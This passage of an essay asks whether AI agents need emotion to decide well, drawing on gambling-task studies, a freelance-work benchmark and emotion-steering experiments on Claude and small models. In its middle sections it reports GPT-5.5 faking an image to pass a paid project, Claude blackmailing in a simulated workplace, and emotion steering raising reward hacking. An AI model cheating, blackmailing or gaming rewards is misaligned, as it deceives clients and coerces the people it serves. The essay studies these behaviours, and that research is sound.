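| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 95% |

The models beat the people by 1.1 to 2.5 standard deviations. For comparison, brain-injured patients fell short of healthy people by 0.57 standard deviations in Moore's meta-analysis.

To find out why, Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. In this model, the value a player attaches to a deck shrinks to a fixed fraction of its size each round, and new results add to it. The fraction was 0.706 for people and 0.942 for Claude. After ten more rounds, a result keeps 0.706¹⁰ ≈ 3% of its weight for a typical person and 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 55% for Claude. But Claude had little opportunity to forget anything, because the program listed all its earlier choices and results before each new choice, while people had to remember most of this themselves.

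The models were also more sensitive than people to the size of a loss. In the fitted model, a loss ten times as large counts about twice as much for a typical person and nearly nine times as much for Claude. That helps with deck B, where one huge penalty cancels many wins.

Neither advantage requires a gut feeling. Li and colleagues also ran two standard strategies that fit in a few lines of code, and most of the language models only came close to their scores. One of them, called upper confidence bound, picks the deck with the highest value of

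average result so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of rounds played, n is how often the player has tried that deck, and c sets how much to explore. After 40 rounds, a deck tried four times gets twice the bonus of a deck tried 16 times, so the program keeps checking neglected decks but does so less and less. It contains nothing that resembles emotion, yet it does well at the game that Damasio's group designed to show what happens without emotional signals. A defender of the necessity claim can fairly reply that a program that can only pick decks is not a capable agent.

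The models may also have learned the answer in training. Psychologists have written about the Iowa Gambling Task since 1994, and the training data surely includes the fact that C and D are the good decks. Li's team changed the wording and the payoffs and rotated the order of the options. The models' choices also improved as the game went on, whereas a model repeating a memorized answer would have chosen well from the start. GPT-4o still preferred D across 19 variations of the task, including economic and medical settings.

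These checks make simple recitation unlikely, but the disguised game keeps the published pattern, in which the options with larger immediate wins are worse in the long run. A model trained on enough text about the task might avoid options with large early wins without learning much from its own results. A version in which the chests with the largest immediate wins are also the best in the long run would reveal this.

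The models did less well when they had to decide how much to risk. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses which colour hides a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. All five models nearly always picked the more common colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people bet more as the odds improved. At 6 to 4, a 90% bet raises the score by 18% on average, so it suits a player who cares only about the average. However, one win and one loss leave the player with 1.9 × 0.1 = 19% of their points, so anyone who repeatedly invested their savings this way would soon lose most of them, as EVR did.

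In people, failing to adjust bets to the odds can be a sign of addiction or depression. Concluding that o4-mini has a similar disorder would be a poor reverse inference, because its bets were close to the strategy that maximises the average score.

### Paid work

EVR struggled in his life outside the laboratory, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a job that takes hours and that a client has to accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The team keeps 230 of the projects private, so memorised answers are much less of a worry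 than in the card game.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

An agent working on a project of this kind has to make many small decisions on its own. If it spent hours on each one, as EVR did when deciding how to file papers, it would finish almost nothing. Agents that complete two in five of these projects therefore do not have a general inability to make decisions.

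AI agents still fall short on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of capabilities. This looks a little like the case of EVR, a patient who also did much better on tests than at work.

The resemblance is probably superficial. EVR still had the skills for his old job and had done it well for years, whereas an agent may fail because it can't inspect a 3D model or use professional software. Scores have also risen rapidly, which fits a missing skill better than a fixed inability to choose. 新智元 attributes part of the July result to a larger budget and to a separate "critic" agent, which reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the money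 ran out. The critic ranked results and ended the search, as emotion may do in people.

One failure concerns honesty rather than competence. GPT-5.5 had no trouble deciding what to do, but it chose to cheat by handing in a faked image of a 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model itself.

These experiments do not prove that emotion is unnecessary. Language models learn from human writing, so the successful agents may contain something that works like emotion. Researchers have to examine the agents' internal workings to find out.

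### Emotion concepts in Claude

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for an emotion by comparing the activations that different texts produce:

d = average activation for texts about the emotion − average activation for other texts

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of d to its activations while it runs and observe what changes.

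In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marzieh Zare describes how they are organised in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Related emotions have similar representations, which differ mainly along two dimensions that roughly match how pleasant and how arousing an emotion is. The representations that the team extracted from stories about other people overlap with those for whoever is speaking in a conversation. Claude also represents the other speaker's emotion separately.

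Steering these representations changed Claude's behavior. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a simulation in which Claude, working in a company, had an opportunity to blackmail someone and did so in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the rate rose to 72%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* reports that strengthening "desperate" also made Claude 14 times as likely to reward hack, or cheat its way to a high score.

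These large effects show that the representations influence what Claude does. Sofroniew's team calls them functional emotions and makes no claim that Claude feels anything. The results give little support to the idea that an AI needs more emotion to behave decently, since strengthening one emotion concept made Claude behave much worse. They don't support removing emotion either, because calm is also an emotion concept, and the version of Claude with more calm never blackmailed anyone. The blackmail figures come from changing two representations at once, so they don't show how much each contributed.

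Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these states should be called emotions. They think emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person responds to it. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They argue that Claude's computation has the same structure for every word it produces, and that an emotion representation affects the output only as any other part of the context does. They are also suspicious of how uniform the representations are, because in human brains the same emotion produces different patterns of activity in different people and situations. To them, a consistent pattern for fear looks more like knowledge of the concept than like being afraid.

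The point about reorganisation is the stronger of the two, but experiments can partly test it. What each layer of a language model attends to depends on the activations it receives, so steering could narrow attention even though the model's structure stays fixed. An agent that reasons in writing can also think for longer or reach a decision sooner. Researchers can measure both effects. Zare concludes, similarly but more mildly, that the steering results show that the model uses these representations, but not that the representations coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act.

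If Goldenberg and Gross are right that AI agents have no emotions, then agents without emotion already complete paid projects, and the claim that emotion is necessary is false. If functional emotions count as emotions, these agents are not a counterexample, and researchers would have to remove those states to learn whether the agents need them.

### Putting a model in a mood

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to induce emotion in models before they made decisions. They asked the models to write a short imagined scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played the Iowa Gambling Task. The main experiment used four fairly small models, each with three kinds of agent program, and 18 games per condition.

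On average, the induced emotion had no significant effect on the scores, whereas an earlier study had found that people's moods affected their early choices. Anger did, however, make Qwen2.5-7B with the simplest program stop exploring and settle on a deck about 11 rounds sooner (p = 0.0003). That result is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the 12 combinations of model and program tested. A change in decision speed is also one of the signs of emotion that Goldenberg and Gross look for. But anger made GPT-oss-20b settle later, and neither change reliably affected the quality of later choices.

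With 18 games per condition, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.95 standard deviations, so the null result doesn't rule out moderate effects. The result is also weak evidence against Damasio for a more basic reason. A somatic marker is attached to a particular option because that option went well or badly before. Anger about an imagined scene contains no information about the decks, so there is no reason to expect it to help anyone choose between them.

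Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered the activations of 23 small models. The models played games such as the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game, in settings taken from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary jobs. The team measured drift, which is how far steering moved each choice as a share of the possible range. If a player can give between $0 and $10, moving from $5 to $2 is a drift of 0.3. They also measured aligned drift, which counts the same move as +0.3 if people with the steered emotion tend to give less and as −0.3 if they tend to give more.

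The most useful part of the study is its control, in which the team steered the models with random vectors that represent no emotion. The table gives the results for three models that reasoned step by step before choosing.

| Model | Drift, emotion | Drift, random | Aligned drift, emotion | Aligned drift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
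| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The random vectors changed choices as much as the emotion vectors did. Steering a small model in any direction disrupts its decisions, and the emotional content at most makes them slightly more like people's. In the Gemma models it has no such effect. Without the random vectors for comparison, a reader might have attributed the whole change to emotion.

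Most models drifted further when they reasoned step by step, so Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes an emotional bias build up. But reasoning seems to amplify disturbances in general, because in Llama-3.2-1B it also increased the drift from random vectors, from 0.349 to 0.401.

It is also unclear how well the steering produced the intended emotions. In a separate check on the Qwen2.5 models, the team steered one layer at a time and asked the model to name its emotion. Even at the most effective strength, "fear" became the most likely answer for only seven of the 88 layers tested. In the main experiment, the team steered a third of the layers together, which may have worked better.

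Emotion directions seem to be common, even in very small models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering shifted the target emotion in the expected direction in all nine models tested. Several of these models, including GPT-2, were trained only to predict text, so pre-training alone can produce such representations, as Sutskever thought possible. But GPT-2 is a very poor agent, so having these representations is not enough for good decisions.

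In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards joy left its writing fluent, but steering it towards anger produced garbled profanity. If the model steered towards anger had then played the card game badly, that would not have shown that anger impairs judgement, because the steering had damaged its ability to write a sentence.

### An artificial somatic marker

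Jared Glover's experiment in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* imitates Damasio's theory most closely. Glover used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and found 310 features in a late layer that respond to emotional text but not to neutral text. When the model read about an experience, he saved the resulting emotional pattern. He added the pattern back when the model met a similar situation, much as a somatic marker is supposed to return.

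The test was a single choice between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been harmed, and a red path, where they had been safe. This was simpler than the Iowa Gambling Task because the model did not have to learn from a series of results. Each condition had 40 valid answers.

| What the model received | Chose the safe path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Emotional pattern only | 22% |
| Written facts only | 52% |
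| Facts and emotional pattern | 80% |

The pattern had no effect by itself, but it improved the choices of a model that also had the facts. Glover compares the model with only the facts to a vmPFC patient and the model with both to a healthy person.

The details make the comparison less convincing. Gemma strongly tends to choose blue and whichever option comes first. When the blue path came first, the facts alone produced 10% safe choices, and adding the pattern raised this to 70%. The totals imply that when the red path came first, about 95% of choices were safe without the pattern and 90% with it, so the pattern helped only when there was a bias to overcome. It may have made danger matter more, as a somatic marker would, or disrupted the bias so that the facts could determine the choice. Testing a random vector of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations, especially since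 random vectors changed choices so easily in Lin's study. Glover also had to use a strength at which about half of the responses went off topic.

Glover left the facts-only model's emotional features in place, so it was an intact model without an addition rather than an injured one.

In another test, Gemma continued stories set in places that resembled a dangerous one to varying degrees. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening the stories were without knowing the condition. For each step up in resemblance, the ratings rose by 0.56 points with no memory, 0.80 with the emotional pattern, 1.20 with a written reminder of a few sentences, and 1.13 with both the pattern and the reminder. The pattern worked in this test without any facts, but less well than the reminder.

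### Removing a component

Steering a model towards calm does not remove its emotion concepts. To remove one, researchers can delete the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here h is the activation, d has a length of 1, and h · d measures how much of d is in h. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Removing part of a model is a much better controlled intervention than a human brain lesion. Researchers can test the same model before and after, repeat the removal on identical copies, remove a different part for comparison, and then restore everything. In EVR's case, researchers had no test of his decisions from before his tumour and could not restore what he had lost.

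The result can still be hard to interpret, because the rest of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. A model that still chooses well after a part is removed may therefore have used that part before. This matters less for the necessity claim because, as Philippi's team argued about Roger, the lost part was not necessary if something else can take over.

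A drop in performance is harder to interpret. The direction for desperation may overlap with the model's idea of failure or loss, so deleting it could remove knowledge that any decision-maker needs. The model might also fail simply because too much was deleted. Sofroniew's team found 171 emotion concepts in Claude. Each activation in Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 numbers, so deleting 171 independent directions would remove about 15% of the dimensions. The right comparison is the same model with 171 random directions deleted.

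Even with that control, a fully trained model may have come to depend on the missing part, as EVR's brain had, so the best test has to start before training ends.

### The experiment that would test the claim best

None of the studies above raises an agent without emotion and then checks whether it can choose. An experiment that did so would need four steps:

1. Before training, the researchers write down what counts as emotion. Goldenberg and Gross's standard is a reasonable start: a lasting state that arises from how the agent interprets its situation and changes its attention, speed and readiness to act. An estimate of future reward would not be enough.
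2. They train several pairs of agents from scratch. In one member of each pair, they keep finding and deleting emotion-like states throughout training. In the other, they delete the same number of random directions. Both are free to develop other ways of choosing.
3. They give all the agents ordinary exams, card games with unfamiliar payoffs, long paid projects, and opportunities to cheat or blackmail someone.
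4. They search the first group again with a different method, in case emotion has returned in a form that the deletions missed.

The exams test for EVR's pattern. If losing emotion affects a machine as it supposedly affected him, the agents without emotion should pass the exams but fail at the games and projects, while their partners do well at everything. If the agents without emotion also fail the exams, the deletions have probably damaged them more generally.

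The experiment would need about 360 projects for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 41% to 31%, but the Remote Labor Index has 240. Researchers could start with smaller agents and simpler work, but those agents must choose well enough for a failure to be informative.

If agents without emotion chose as well as their partners, the necessity claim would be false under the agreed definition. If they kept failing regardless of training time or design, the claim would become much more plausible, although someone might still invent a design that worked. The strongest support would come from agents that became competent only when emotion reappeared despite the deletions.

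A lack of emotion might affect agents' conduct differently from their competence. Agents without emotion might finish their projects but cheat or blackmail more often than their partners, which would support the decency claim but count against the necessity claim. They might also behave better, as Claude did with less desperation.
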